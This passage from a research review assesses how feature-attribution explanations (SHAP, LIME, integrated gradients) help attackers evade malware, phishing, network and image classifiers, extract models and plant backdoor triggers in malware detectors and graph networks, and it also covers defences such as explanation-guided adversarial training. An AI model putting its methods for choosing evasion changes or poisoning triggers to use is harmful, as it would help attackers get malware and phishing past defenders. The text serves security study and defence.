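where the system says "yes" if the score is at least 1. The score is 22, and the Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10. A3 has the largest value, but removing it leaves a score of 2 and the same decision. The decision changes only if A1 and A2 both go.

Calculating Shapley values for the decision itself fixes part of this. The values become 0.5, 0.5 and 0, correctly giving A3 no credit. However, a system that outputs "yes" only when A1 and A2 are both present has the same values, and removing either one flips its decision. A third system also has these values, but removing A3 alone flips its decision. The attacker can't tell from the values which system they face.

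Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to methods whose attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output, and which give a feature that doesn't interact with others the same attribution it would get if its part of the model stood alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

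According to the theorem, no rule that uses only a feature's attribution can guarantee better results than guessing when predicting whether the score rises or falls as the feature increases near the input. For any attribution and any behaviour near the input, some model has both, because its score can vary as needed between the input and the baseline.

The theorem assumes a flexible class of models and features with more than a few possible values, so it doesn't directly cover the yes-or-no features that many malware detectors use. It also concerns the worst case, and explanation methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested the methods on networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but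 every method did about as well as guessing on images.

Baseline contributions can still guide a successful attack. *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (2026) compares an attack that concentrates on pixels with large SHAP values to a standard attack that uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. At strengths meant to keep the changes imperceptible, the SHAP attack led to misclassification of 73% of pictures and the gradient attack 52%. The attacks also differ in how they spread their changes over the picture, so the result doesn't show that SHAP values are the better guide to what a single change will do.

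### Which quantity suits which attack

Neighbourhood sensitivity is the right quantity for an attacker who plans to change one feature, or many features very slightly. Ancona and colleagues give evasion attacks on images as an example. Baseline contributions are more useful to an attacker who can move many features towards the baseline together.

Sensitivity can fail in that second case. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a network whose output levels off once two inputs add up to 1. An attacker who tested the inputs one at a time would see no change in the output and give up. But the contributions measured against a baseline are 0.5 for each input, which correctly suggests that removing both would lower the output.

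Ancona and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they removed pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit. The output changed faster at first when they followed the ranking from occlusion, which tests pixels one at a time, but after about 20 pixels the ranking from integrated gradients worked better. They also proved that none of the methods they studied can correctly predict the effect of removing every possible set of features unless the model is linear, because one number per feature isn't enough to describe how features interact.

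An attacker who uses baseline contributions can at least choose a baseline that matches the input on every feature they can't change. For A, this removes the misleading credit for missing references.

### Why the explanation goes out of date

Suppose the lender did allow A to close their account and reapply as a newcomer. A's sensitivities are 1 for customer status, 3 for missed payments and 0 for missing references. If A closes the account first, the score falls from 3 to 2, still above the threshold of 1.5. Going by the old explanation, A would clear the missed payments next, but A is now in the same position as B, for whom clearing them doesn't change the score. A new explanation would give sensitivities of 0 for missed payments and 2 for missing references.

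The attacker should recompute the explanation after any change large enough to alter the effects of the other features. After a very small change, the old explanation is usually still good, unless the score curves strongly near the input or the input is close to a jump in the score. In a linear model, the sensitivities are the same at every input, so they never need to be recomputed.

Recomputing the explanation can take many queries for someone who can only query the model. At 5,000 queries per explanation, ten rounds of LIME take 50,000. The search method of Fernández-Loría and colleagues queries the decision system directly instead of computing attributions. It takes the most promising set of changes so far, tries adding each remaining feature in turn, and scores the input again each time. Because it tests combinations, it can find pairs of changes that work only together.

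Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend querying a model directly to learn how it behaves near an input, although their guarantees can require many queries. They calculate that checking whether a model responds to small changes in ten features could take roughly 20,000 queries, even if there is a limit on how steeply its output can change.

### Experiments with individual inputs

Göpfert and colleagues tested whether local explanations could locate the cause of a single wrong decision. They attacked Google's Inception network by altering one region at a time in 112 photographs, always aiming for the label "wolf spider". This produced 608 successful attacks, often several in different regions of the same photograph. They then compared the altered region with the pixels that three local methods highlighted. LIME matched the region best, with an average rank of 1.36 among the three methods,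 against 2.58 for plain gradients.

A global explanation of the label "wolf spider" could not have located these regions, because they differed from one attack to the next. But Göpfert and colleagues explained the pictures after attacking them, so the experiment doesn't show how much an explanation helps to plan an attack.

*Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) also studied planning. Amich and Eshete attacked eight classifiers: five that detect Windows malware from its behaviour (CuckooTrace), two that detect it from properties of the file (EMBER), and one that recognises handwritten digits (MNIST). Their attacker doesn't know the model but knows which features it uses. They changed only the features and did not build altered programs to check that they still worked.

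They first ran attacks without explanations, then used LIME or SHAP on the altered inputs to see which label each changed feature supported. On average, 36% of the changes worked against the attacker by supporting the original, correct label. They then repeated the attacks, but explained each input beforehand and changed only the features that supported the correct label.

| Classifier | Accuracy after unguided attack | Accuracy after guided attack | Changes against the attacker, unguided | Changes against the attacker, guided |
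|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuckooTrace, neural network | 6.1% | 0% | 33.0% | 14.2% |
| CuckooTrace, logistic regression | 21.8% | 0% | 38.9% | 6.0% |
| CuckooTrace, random forest | 18.6% | 0% | 60.7% | 51.3% |
| CuckooTrace, decision tree | 7.8% | 1.4% | 37.9% | 3.4% |
| CuckooTrace, extra trees | 16.3% | 0% | 54.6% | 1.2% |
| EMBER, boosted trees | 56.1% | 27.2% | 7.5% | 2.7% |
| EMBER, neural network | 12.1% | 11.7% | 4.9% | 2.7% |
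| MNIST, neural network | 33.1% | 24.7% | 49.4% | 43.4% |

Guidance lowered the classifiers' accuracy by a further 13.4 percentage points on average. The extra drop was nearly 29 points for the boosted trees but less than half a point for the neural network on the same data, where few of the unguided changes had worked against the attacker.

The percentages of counterproductive changes are less certain, because they depend on LIME and SHAP being right. Half of the guided changes to the random forest's inputs still appear to work against the attacker, although every attack succeeded. Some of those features may have begun to push the prediction the other way once the attacker altered others, which would make the explanation outdated. Amich and Eshete instead suspect errors and instability in the explanation methods. The extra-trees model, which also combines many trees, shows no such effect.

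The 13.4-point gain shows that explanations help, but not that they have to be local, because Amich and Eshete compared guided attacks with unguided ones and never gave an attacker a global ranking. The logistic regression is linear, so one fixed list of weights would have told the attacker which features to change in every program. Yet guidance improved the attack on it by almost 22 points, more than on six of the other seven classifiers. Much of the benefit may therefore come from just knowing which way each feature pushes the decision. Measuring the benefit of locality separately would require two guided attacks on the same inputs, with the same number of changes allowed, one using an explanation of each input and the other using a single ranking for the whole dataset.

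## How much do explanations help evasion, and does the choice of method matter?

Rosenberg and colleagues tested explanation-guided evasion against the set of 100 decision trees that reads 2,381 features of a file. This target was trained on data from EMBER, a public dataset of malicious and harmless programs. The test used 97,570 malicious Windows programs that the target had detected before the attack. The attacker sees only the target's labels. For each program, the attacker explains the output of a substitute neural network, sets aside the features that are hard to change without breaking the program, and changes the others in order of importance until the target labels the program harmless.

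The substitute always has a different architecture from the target. Rosenberg and colleagues varied what else the attacker knows:

- **Same data and features:** both models learn from the same files and use the same features.
- **Different data:** each model learns from its own half of the training files, 300,000 each.
- **Different data and features:** each model also gets its own random selection of 1,190 features.

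The table gives the share of programs that got past the target, with the average number of features changed in brackets.

| Ranking | Same data and features | Different data | Different data and features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 37.7% (3.5) | 34.6% (3.8) | 34.2% (3.9) |
| DeepLIFT | 37.7% (3.5) | 34.4% (3.9) | 34.0% (3.9) |
| Relevance propagation | 37.7% (3.5) | 34.4% (3.9) | 34.1% (3.9) |
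| SHAP | 37.7% (3.5) | 35.1% (3.8) | 34.4% (3.9) |
| Random | 36.4% (4.1) | 11.5% (3.6) | 0.11% (7.9) |

The choice of explanation method hardly matters here. The largest gap between any two methods is 0.7 percentage points, even though Warnecke and colleagues found KernelSHAP much less accurate than the white-box methods. One likely reason is that this attack doesn't need very accurate explanations. It changes only three or four features on average, and if one change fails, the attacker moves on to the next.

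### Do explanations transfer between models?

The attack relies on transferability of explainability, meaning that the substitute and target models give weight to similar features. This differs from the better-known transferability of adversarial examples, where an altered input that fools one model often fools another. Transferability of explainability concerns the features that matter for the original input, so the attacker still has to decide how to change them.

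To measure it, Rosenberg and colleagues compared the substitute's ranking of the features with the target's, using Kendall's tau. This takes every pair of features and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (all pairs)

with an adjustment for ties. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings score about 0.

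| Ranking | Same data and features | Different data | Different data and features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.991 | 0.832 | 0.660 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.992 | 0.797 | 0.641 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.992 | 0.801 | 0.652 |
| SHAP | 0.989 | 0.889 | 0.682 |
| Random | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.007 |

Without ties, a tau of 0.66 means the two rankings order 83% of pairs the same way. A weighted tau, which gives more importance to the top of the list, stays above 0.92 for all four methods at every level of knowledge.

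These correlations are hard to interpret because three of the four methods don't work on decision trees, so they can't explain the target. Rosenberg and colleagues name only DeepExplain, a software package for neural networks, as their source of explanations, and they don't say how they ranked the target's features. They may have used SHAP, the target's split-based importance, or a neural network in place of the target. If they used split-based importance, they compared a local ranking with a global one.

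The scores are also surprisingly high, given that only 55% to 70% of the top ten features matched in Warnecke and colleagues' test of substitutes. The baseline may partly explain the difference. Rosenberg and colleagues used a baseline of zeros, and in any model, integrated gradients gives zero weight to a feature that equals its baseline.

For example, suppose a program has non-zero values for 500 of the 2,381 features, both models use all 500, and an analyst ranks features by the size of their weights. Both rankings will put those 500 features above the other 1,881. Even if the models put the 500 in unrelated orders, tau will be about 0.88.

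The success rates don't have this problem, because the attack uses only the substitute's ranking and Rosenberg and colleagues tested the altered programs on the real target. This makes the success rates better evidence than the correlations that explanations transfer. Other researchers have since built on the idea. *Explainable AI-based Intrusion Detection System for Industry 5.0* (2024), a survey, describes ETA, which attacks network monitoring systems by using a substitute to choose the important features and then following the substitute's gradients.

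### Is a random ranking a good comparison?

When the attacker has the target's training data and features, explanations raise the success rate by only about 1.3 percentage points, or about 1,300 programs, and reduce the number of feature changes by about 0.6 per program. The attacker works through a fixed list of easily changed features until the program evades the target, so the order of the list should affect the number of changes more than the final success rate.

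Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that Anderson and colleagues had earlier attacked the same classifier, using trial and error to learn which changes to make, and succeeded less than 25% of the time. But the random ranking beats that attack too, so explanations can't account for most of the improvement.

When attackers know less, explanation-guided attacks beat a random ranking by much more, 34% to 11.5% and then 34% to 0.11%. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when the attacker knows little. However, the random ranking's decline is puzzling, because a random ranking contains no information about the training data, so giving the substitute different training data shouldn't make the ranking any worse. The target was also trained on half as many files, but its accuracy fell by just 0.34 points and the guided attacks lost only about three points.

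When the features differ as well, the attacker wastes some changes on features that the target doesn't use. This probably isn't enough to explain a success rate of 0.11%, since the target also used nearly two-thirds of the substitute's features. An unlucky random ranking or a limit on the number of changes might explain it, but Rosenberg and colleagues don't report how many random rankings they tried or any such limit. The large gap is therefore weak evidence of how much explanations help.

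Even a well-run random comparison shows only that some information about the model is better than none. A global ranking also contains such information, and simple statistics about the data might be enough too. *Mate! Are You Really Aware?* (2021) uses a more demanding comparison for Android malware detectors, between changing 75 features chosen with explanations and changing 75 features chosen by counting how often they occur.

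A fair comparison also needs changes of the same size. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares an evasion attack that doesn't use explanations with random noise of the same maximum size. On one set of boosted trees, the attack succeeded 64.7% of the time and the noise 26.1%. On TabICL, a neural network for tables, large amounts of noise worked almost as well as the attack. Without this comparison, TabICL's high evasion rate would have been credited to the attack instead of the model's fragility to noise.

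*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help with model extraction. It took an existing attack that uses LIME or SHAP to choose which features to vary in its next queries, and replaced that choice with a random one while keeping the rest of the attack the same. Across six datasets and five types of model, the explanations gave no systematic advantage. LIME's output did help in another way, because it includes the boundaries of the ranges into which LIME divides each feature, which are useful values to query. But these boundaries come from the background data rather than the model, and the attacker could get similar benefits by calculating them from their own data.

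### Has anyone compared local and global rankings?

No experiment appears to have run the same evasion attack with both a local and a global ranking. Rosenberg and colleagues, like Amich and Eshete, use only separate explanations for each program. Other attacks use only dataset-wide information. *Feature Importance Guided Attack* (2021) ranks the features of a whole dataset with any of five methods. *MISLEAD* (Khazanchi, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2024) describes both local and global uses of SHAP, but its attack chooses the direction to move each feature from a single table compiled from the whole dataset.

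Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues (2026) come closest to a comparison in *When Explanations Help Attackers*. They attacked a neural network that classifies an internet connection as malicious or harmless using six values from each of its first ten packets. They calculated DeepSHAP values for 100 malicious connections and used each feature's median to produce one global ranking. The attack changes the top three features one at a time and succeeds if any one change makes the network classify the connection as harmless.

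The attack succeeded for 94% of connections without a local explanation, compared with 54% when the attacker tried three random features. A local explanation therefore isn't always necessary. Random choice is again a fairly weak baseline, because packets after the sixth have almost no effect on the network's output, so 24 of the 60 features are nearly useless to the attacker.

Mangiacapre and colleagues say that another attack, which uses a separate SHAP explanation for each connection, often makes unrealistic changes, but they didn't run it on their own network. The difference between their 94% and the 37.7% for malware doesn't show that global rankings work better, because the targets, features and permitted changes all differ.

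### SHAP values against gradients on images

With images, the attacker can change every pixel slightly, so the question is how to distribute the changes. In *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values*, Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein compare two white-box attacks. One is the fast gradient sign method, which changes each pixel x by a fixed amount:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∂L/∂x)

Here L is the loss, the measure of error that the network minimised during training, and ε is the strength of the attack. Mollard and colleagues used a version that splits the change into smaller steps and recalculates the gradient at each step. Their own attack changes only pixels with large SHAP values, each by an amount proportional to its SHAP value.

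| Dataset | Misclassified, gradient attack | Misclassified, SHAP attack | Gradient strength | SHAP strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 52% | 73% | 0.2 | 50 |
| Cats and dogs | 98% | 89% | 0.01 | 80 |
| Handwritten digits | 34% | 60% | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Human faces | 69% | 98% | 0.2 | 60 |

The SHAP attack did better than the gradient attack on three of the four datasets, but their strength settings aren't comparable. A gradient strength of 0.2 changes a pixel by up to a fifth of the range from black to white, whereas the SHAP strength multiplies each pixel's SHAP value. Mollard and colleagues set both by eye so that the changes were barely visible or, for the digits, equally visible. They report neither the largest change to a pixel nor the total change to a picture, so one attack may have changed the pictures more. They also don't compare the attacks with random changes.

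Mollard and colleagues attribute the gradient attack's failures to gradient masking, where the gradient stops being informative. When a network is almost certain of its answer, the loss is nearly flat, and the sign of the gradient can point the wrong way. The attack even made the network more confident about some pictures. SHAP values avoid this problem because they are computed from the network's output rather than its loss. But an attacker could also take the gradient of the output, which Mollard and colleagues didn't test, so their results don't show that SHAP values are better than gradients in general.

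It is also unclear exactly how the SHAP attack works. Mollard and colleagues say that it moves pixels that support the correct label towards a neutral brightness and pixels that oppose it towards black or white, but their formula moves both kinds towards the middle of the range. They acknowledge that the attack needs plenty of data and may need a lot of computing power for large pictures.

### When the target returns an explanation

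So far, the attacker has calculated the explanations, but a service might also return one with every answer. Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations*, measured how many queries this saves. They attacked ResNet-50, an image network, using 100 pictures that it had classified correctly.

An attacker without an explanation can estimate the gradient from queries. For each of B random directions u, the attacker moves the picture x a small step δ forwards and backwards and compares the scores:

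estimated gradient = 1/(2δB) · Σ [f(x + δu) − f(x − δu)]·u

This takes many queries. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and a random direction among so many is almost at right angles to the gradient, so each comparison reveals very little. Quan and colleagues therefore mix the returned explanation into each direction:

u = √λ·(random direction) + √(1 − λ)·e

Here e is the explanation, scaled to length 1, and λ is between 0 and 1. A smaller λ means the attacker relies more on the explanation.

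Their argument is that this trades random error for systematic error. Let n be the number of values in the picture, G the length of the true gradient, and θ the angle between the gradient and the explanation. With no explanation (λ = 1), the variance of the estimate is (n + 1)·G²/B. With only the explanation (λ = 0), the variance is zero. The systematic error, or bias, is

(1 − λ)²·G²·(1 − cos²θ)

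If the explanation points in the same direction as the gradient, cos θ is 1 and there is no bias. Otherwise, the attacker gets a consistent but wrong answer.

This explains why explanations could help, but not by how much. In the experiments, λ is 0.9, and the main term of the variance is proportional to λ². By the paper's formula, the explanation therefore reduces the variance by only about 19%, which would save about a fifth of the queries. But the formula assumes random directions about 390 times as long as e. The experiments probably used shorter ones, in which case the explanation would have had much more influence.

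The measured benefit of using explanations was large. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded within a given number of queries when the attacker mixed in the explanation directly. SmoothGrad, one of the methods in the table, averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the picture.

| Explanation returned | Probabilities, 1,000 queries | Probabilities, 8,000 queries | Labels only, 1,000 queries | Labels only, 8,000 queries |
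|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 20.0% | 1.7% | 18.6% |
| Gradient | 76.7% | 83.3% | 61.0% | 100% |
| SmoothGrad | 26.7% | 26.7% | 68.8% | 98.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 23.3% | 23.3% | 23.8% | 76.3% |

The label-only attacks could change the image ten times as much, so the two halves of the table aren't comparable. Quan and colleagues summarise the reduction in queries as about tenfold for all three methods. But with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, the attack that used probabilities stopped making progress after 1,000 queries, which they attribute to bias.

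The choice of method matters much more in Quan and colleagues' attack on images than it did for malware. Rosenberg and colleagues used explanations only to choose features, and any reasonable ranking was good enough for that. Quan and colleagues use explanations to choose the direction in which to change the image, so the gradient works best, and integrated gradients, which point in a somewhat different direction, work less well. The direct attack did worse with Grad-CAM than with no explanation.

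An attacker can avoid some of these problems by training a substitute to match both the target's answers and its explanations. When the target returned probabilities, this cut the number of queries by a factor of ten for SmoothGrad and two to three for integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. When the target returned only the size of each pixel's weight, and not whether the pixel counted for or against the label, gradient-based explanations still cut the queries by a factor of two to five, but LIME and Grad-CAM helped only slightly.

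A service that returns gradients gives the attacker some of the benefits of white-box access, even if it otherwise returns only labels. The explanation must be local, because the attacker needs the gradient for the current picture. Quan and colleagues didn't test whether an average over many pictures would have helped.

### Training a network to resist evasion

Explanations can also play a part in defence. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, combine them with adversarial training, which shows a network attacked pictures during training so that it learns to classify them correctly. Their method, EGAT, minimises the sum of four terms:

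L = L_cls + 0.5·L_adv + L_egl + L_reg

- **L_cls** is the ordinary classification error.
- **L_adv** measures how much an attack changes the network's output and its Grad-CAM explanation.
- **L_egl** measures how much the explanation differs from a guide to the important parts of the picture. To avoid paying people to mark these parts, Chen and colleagues use a greyscale copy of the picture as a rough guide.
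- **L_reg** trains the network on blends of two pictures with the same label and favours explanations that highlight fewer pixels.

They tested ResNet-50 on eight sets of photographs, four of them from wildlife cameras. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.02, in ten steps that each followed the gradient. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best rival method | EGAT | EGAT without L_egl |
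|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 38.5% | 77.4% | 98.2% | 97.3% |
| LabelMe | 4.2% | 7.3% | 55.7% | 55.7% |
| SUN09 | 7.0% | 12.4% | 52.2% | 55.2% |
| VOC2007 | 13.0% | 15.6% | 45.2% | 47.6% |
| Location 38 | 9.8% | 41.9% | 54.5% | 54.3% |
| Location 43 | 16.4% | 18.4% | 48.3% | 49.6% |
| Location 46 | 3.6% | 3.8% | 42.4% | 42.8% |
| Location 100 | 12.1% | 24.0% | 55.3% | 62.4% |

EGAT does far better than its rivals, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures is about the same as with ordinary training. Chen and colleagues report an overall gain in accuracy under attack of 37%, with 16% more training time. But the last column shows that the guide contributes nothing to this gain, since average accuracy under attack rises slightly without it, from 56.5% to 58.1%. Removing L_adv and keeping the guide lowers accuracy to between 4% and 36% on seven of the eight datasets. The protection comes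 mainly from adversarial training, though L_adv includes a term that keeps explanations stable, and Chen and colleagues didn't test the method without that term. They recommend the guide mainly because it improves the explanations.

Chen and colleagues tested four kinds of attack, none of which used explanations to choose what to change. A network with stable explanations might even help an attacker who did use them, since an explanation would stay accurate for longer as the attacker altered the picture. The greyscale guide also has no obvious equivalent for the features of a program file, so a malware scanner would need a different guide or have to rely on adversarial training alone.

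## When is a dataset-wide explanation enough for an attacker?

The argument for local explanations assumes that the attacker tailors each change to one input. Some attackers make the same change to thousands of inputs, or prepare a single pattern that has to work on all of them. An explanation of one input is much less useful to these attackers.

### One ranking for every phishing page

In *Feature Importance Guided Attack, a Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack for Tabular Datasets* (2021), Gressel, Hegde and colleagues attacked classifiers that detect phishing pages, which imitate trusted websites to steal people's details. Their main dataset has 348,739 web pages with 52 features each, such as the number of links. The attacker doesn't know what kind of model the defender uses, but knows the features and their average values for phishing and legitimate pages.

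The FIGA attack ranks the features once for the whole dataset. It then moves the top n features of every phishing page toward the average legitimate page. The ranking and the direction are the same for every page.

Gressel and colleagues tried five methods of ranking features. One of them, permutation importance, explains a model. Another, information gain, measures how well a feature separates the two classes and needs only labelled data, so its ranking does not explain any model. That ranking helps the attacker only if the defender's model has learned the same patterns.

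The table shows the best result against each classifier on the main dataset, first with features edited freely and then on real pages. The success rate is the relative fall in the share of phishing pages detected, and ε is the strength of the attack.

| Classifier | Success, free editing | Features changed | ε | Success, real pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 100% | 6 | 0.25 | 1.4% |
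| Simple neural network | 100% | 7 | 0.57 | 12.7% |
| Neural network for tables | 100% | 49 | 0.49 | 21.1% |
| Decision tree | 98.7% | 25 | 4.0 | 24.0% |
| Boosted trees | 99.5% | 20 | 4.0 | 8.5% |
| Random forest | 96.2% | 21 | 4.0 | 10.7% |

The paper's summary figures don't all match its results. The abstract gives an average success rate of 94% for free editing across five datasets, but the best results for each model and dataset average over 99%. For real pages, the abstract gives 13.05% and the introduction gives 52%. The abstract is right, since the last column averages 13%.

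Gressel and colleagues attribute the drop on real pages mainly to the limits on what they could change. They added only material that visitors would not see, so they could change just eight of the 52 features. An attack guided by a local explanation would have faced the same limits, so the drop isn't evidence against global rankings.

### Large changes make up for a crude ranking

The results for free editing depend on very large changes. Suppose every feature is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and S is the sum of a page's 52 scaled values. FIGA moves each of the n chosen features by

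ε·S / n

but stops at 0 or 1. Against the boosted trees, ε is 4 and n is 20, so the formula gives at least 1 for any page where S is 5 or more. All 20 features of such a page go to the lowest or highest value in the dataset, whatever they were before. Gressel and colleagues chose a wide range for ε partly because the average legitimate page is 2.7 times the size of the average phishing page, but they also wanted to see what the attack could do without a limit.

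An attacker who overwrites 20 of 52 features doesn't much need to know how those features affected the original page. The three classifiers that don't use trees needed much smaller changes, and altering a single feature could be enough if the change was large. This is easy to explain for logistic regression, because a linear model has the same weights for every page. The tree models can contain many interactions, and all three needed the largest ε in the search to reach their best results.

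The choice of ranking method made little difference, especially against the models that don't use trees. Gressel and colleagues conclude that the number of features and the size of the change matter far more. They didn't try a random ranking, so it's hard to say how much the ranking contributed. They also searched for the best settings against each classifier separately, which an attacker with no access to the target couldn't do.

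Khazanchi and colleagues keep the changes smaller by adding a search for each input. They use a table of SHAP values from the whole dataset to decide whether to raise or lower each feature, and the search finds the smallest change that flips the decision on the current input. They tested this on a bank's marketing data, with features scaled from 0 to 1. When no feature could move by more than 0.2, the attack succeeded for 99% of inputs against logistic regression, 95% against another linear model, 86% against boosted trees, and 58% against a support vector machine with a curved boundary. With a limit of 0.3, it succeeded for at least 94% of inputs against each of the four models.

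One set of directions therefore works almost perfectly on linear models, and larger changes make up for its errors on the other models. Four models on one dataset are not much evidence, but the pattern is the same for phishing pages.

### One trigger for all malware

A backdoor attacker has a stronger reason to use a dataset-wide explanation. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer et al., 2020) covers security companies that train their detectors on files submitted by the public. The attacker submits harmless files that contain a trigger. Independent virus scanners correctly label these files harmless, and the detector learns to associate the trigger with harmless files. Malware with the same trigger can then get past the detector.

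The attacker has to choose the trigger before training and wants it to work on any malware released later. Severi and colleagues therefore calculate SHAP values for every file in a dataset and sum them for each feature, either with their signs or as absolute values.

The lender's model shows the difference. Using the baseline (0,0,0), the table adds up the Shapley values over all eight possible applicants.

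| | x1 (existing customer) | x2 (missed payments) | x3 (missing references) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Absolute sum | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Customer status (x1) has a value of 1.5 for one applicant, 0.5 for another and −1 for a third. These values partly cancel in the signed sum, so x1 appears less important than x2. The absolute sum gives the two features equal importance but doesn't show whether either one raises or lowers the score.

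In Severi and colleagues' malware detectors, a large negative signed sum means that a feature usually counts towards "harmless". A sum near zero can mean either that the feature has no effect or that it has strong effects in both directions that cancel out. The absolute sum distinguishes these cases. Severi and colleagues compare it to split-based importance in trees, which also doesn't show direction.

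Both sums hide interactions, but this probably matters less for a backdoor than for evasion. An evasion attacker has to work with the model's existing response to an input, whereas a backdoor attacker trains the model to respond in a new way. The new response has to be strong enough to outweigh the other features of any program that contains the trigger.

### Results by explainer and access

Severi and colleagues mainly attacked two detectors, a set of boosted trees and a neural network, both trained on 600,000 Windows files from EMBER. The table shows how much of the malware that a detector caught before the attack it still caught afterwards, when the malware carried the trigger, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The attacker's files made up 1% of the training data, except in the two runs with substitutes, for which Severi and colleagues don't state a rate.

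| Target | Access to target | Source of SHAP values | Features available | Features in trigger | Still detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | Full | TreeSHAP | All 2,351 | 8 | 2.8% |
| Neural network | Full | GradientSHAP | All 2,351 | 32 | 5.1% |
| Boosted trees | Full | TreeSHAP | 17 | 17 | 55.8% |
| Boosted trees | Queries | KernelSHAP | 17 | 17 | 44.6% |
| Boosted trees | None | Substitute neural network | 17 | 17 | 54.5% |
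| Neural network | None | Substitute boosted trees | 17 | 17 | 56.8% |

The 17 features are the ones Severi and colleagues could reliably change in real programs. Restricting the attack to these features weakens it far more than the loss of access does.

The table is not a fair test of the explainers because the runs differ in other ways. The first two, for example, have different targets, trigger sizes and methods of choosing the trigger. The closest comparison is between TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP on the boosted trees with 17 features. With the same strategy, the model still detected 55.8% of malware when the attacker used TreeSHAP and 44.6% when the attacker used KernelSHAP. The KernelSHAP attack was therefore stronger, although Severi and colleagues describe that attacker as slightly weaker than one with a model-specific explainer. The gap may be due to chance, but these results show no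 sign that reading the model's internals helped. KernelSHAP's main drawback was that it took much more computation.

Severi and colleagues call their attack model-agnostic. The step that adds up SHAP values works for any classifier, but most of the results rely on TreeSHAP and GradientSHAP, which work only for certain kinds of classifiers.

The attacker doesn't need the whole dataset either. When Severi and colleagues used 20% of the training data to choose a 16-feature trigger, the result changed by about four percentage points. A sum over 120,000 files probably ranks the features in much the same order as a sum over 600,000. By contrast, an evasion attacker who needs a local explanation must have the specific input.

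The choice between signed and absolute sums affects how easy the attack is to notice. Triggers based on absolute sums often made an untampered neural network classify harmless files as malicious, as might be expected since absolute sums ignore direction. Triggers based on signed sums changed that network's accuracy on harmless files by only about 0.3 percentage points.

Severi and colleagues also tested a defence that looks for unusual files using only the 32 most important features, so the defender benefits from a global ranking too. The defence found all 6,000 of the attacker's files when the trigger came from absolute sums, but only about 200 when it came from signed sums. But with only 17 features available, the signed triggers were weak, and the detectors still caught 83% to 85% of the malware. The two strategies also choose the trigger's values differently, so the sums may not be the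 only cause of these differences.

These experiments don't show how much the attack gains from explanations, because all three strategies use SHAP values and none is compared with a random trigger. Xu and colleagues say the attack succeeds up to three times as often as a greedy algorithm that doesn't use explanations, but the greedy algorithm that Severi and colleagues describe does use SHAP values.

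### The same trigger in different places

In *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Xue and Picek, 2021), the attacker uses the same trigger throughout but chooses where to put it from a local explanation of each graph or node. The attacker can change part of the training data, including the labels.

A global ranking of positions wouldn't make sense for whole graphs. The fifth atom in one molecule has no counterpart in another, so the attacker has to examine each molecule separately.

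Xu and colleagues compared three positions for the trigger: random, most important and least important. They used GNNExplainer for whole graphs and GraphLIME, a relative of LIME, to choose among a single node's features. The table shows how often the network assigned inputs containing the trigger to the attacker's chosen class.

| Data | Network | Random | Most important | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
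| Molecules | GIN | 98.2% | 93.7% | 97.7% |
| Molecules | GraphSAGE | 79.7% | 73.6% | 82.2% |
| Facebook activity | GIN | 100% | 95.4% | 100% |
| Facebook activity | GraphSAGE | 64.2% | 67.2% | 69.6% |
| Scientific papers (Cora) | GAT | 86.0% | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Scientific papers (CiteSeer) | GAT | 96.4% | 95.3% | 96.3% |

On average, putting the trigger in the least important position raises the success rate by less than a percentage point over a random position. The explanation mainly helps the attacker avoid the most important position, which is about 2.6 percentage points worse than random. Xu and colleagues prefer the least important position because they expect defenders to be less likely to notice the trigger there, but they didn't test this against a detector.

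In their 2023 follow-up, Xu and colleagues used GNNExplainer on the two sets of scientific papers. The least important features gave success rates of 98.7% to 99.9%, compared with 90.1% to 98.5% for the most important ones. The largest gap, 8.6 points, was for one network on Cora, and the other gaps were two points or less. The follow-up didn't test random positions, so it doesn't show whether choosing features by explanation works better than choosing them at random.

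Xu and colleagues' experiment suggests why the most important features are a poor place for the trigger. After the attack, they explained the tampered network's decisions and checked whether it relied on the features where they had put the trigger. It usually did when the attack succeeded and often didn't when the attack failed. The exception was the network with the 8.6-point gap, which relied on those features even when the attack failed and still assigned the papers to their original classes. Xu and colleagues conclude that this network had learned the trigger but still recognised the original pattern in the same features.

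Each feature in these datasets records whether a paper contains a particular word, so a global ranking would have been possible, but neither study tested one.

Defenders can use local explanations too. *DMGNN* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) looks for a small change to the graph that flips a node's predicted class. If the node carries a trigger, removing it should flip the class, so the method finds the likely trigger and deletes it. Sui and colleagues chose local explanations because some attacks adapt the trigger to each input, and a single explanation of the whole model could miss such triggers.

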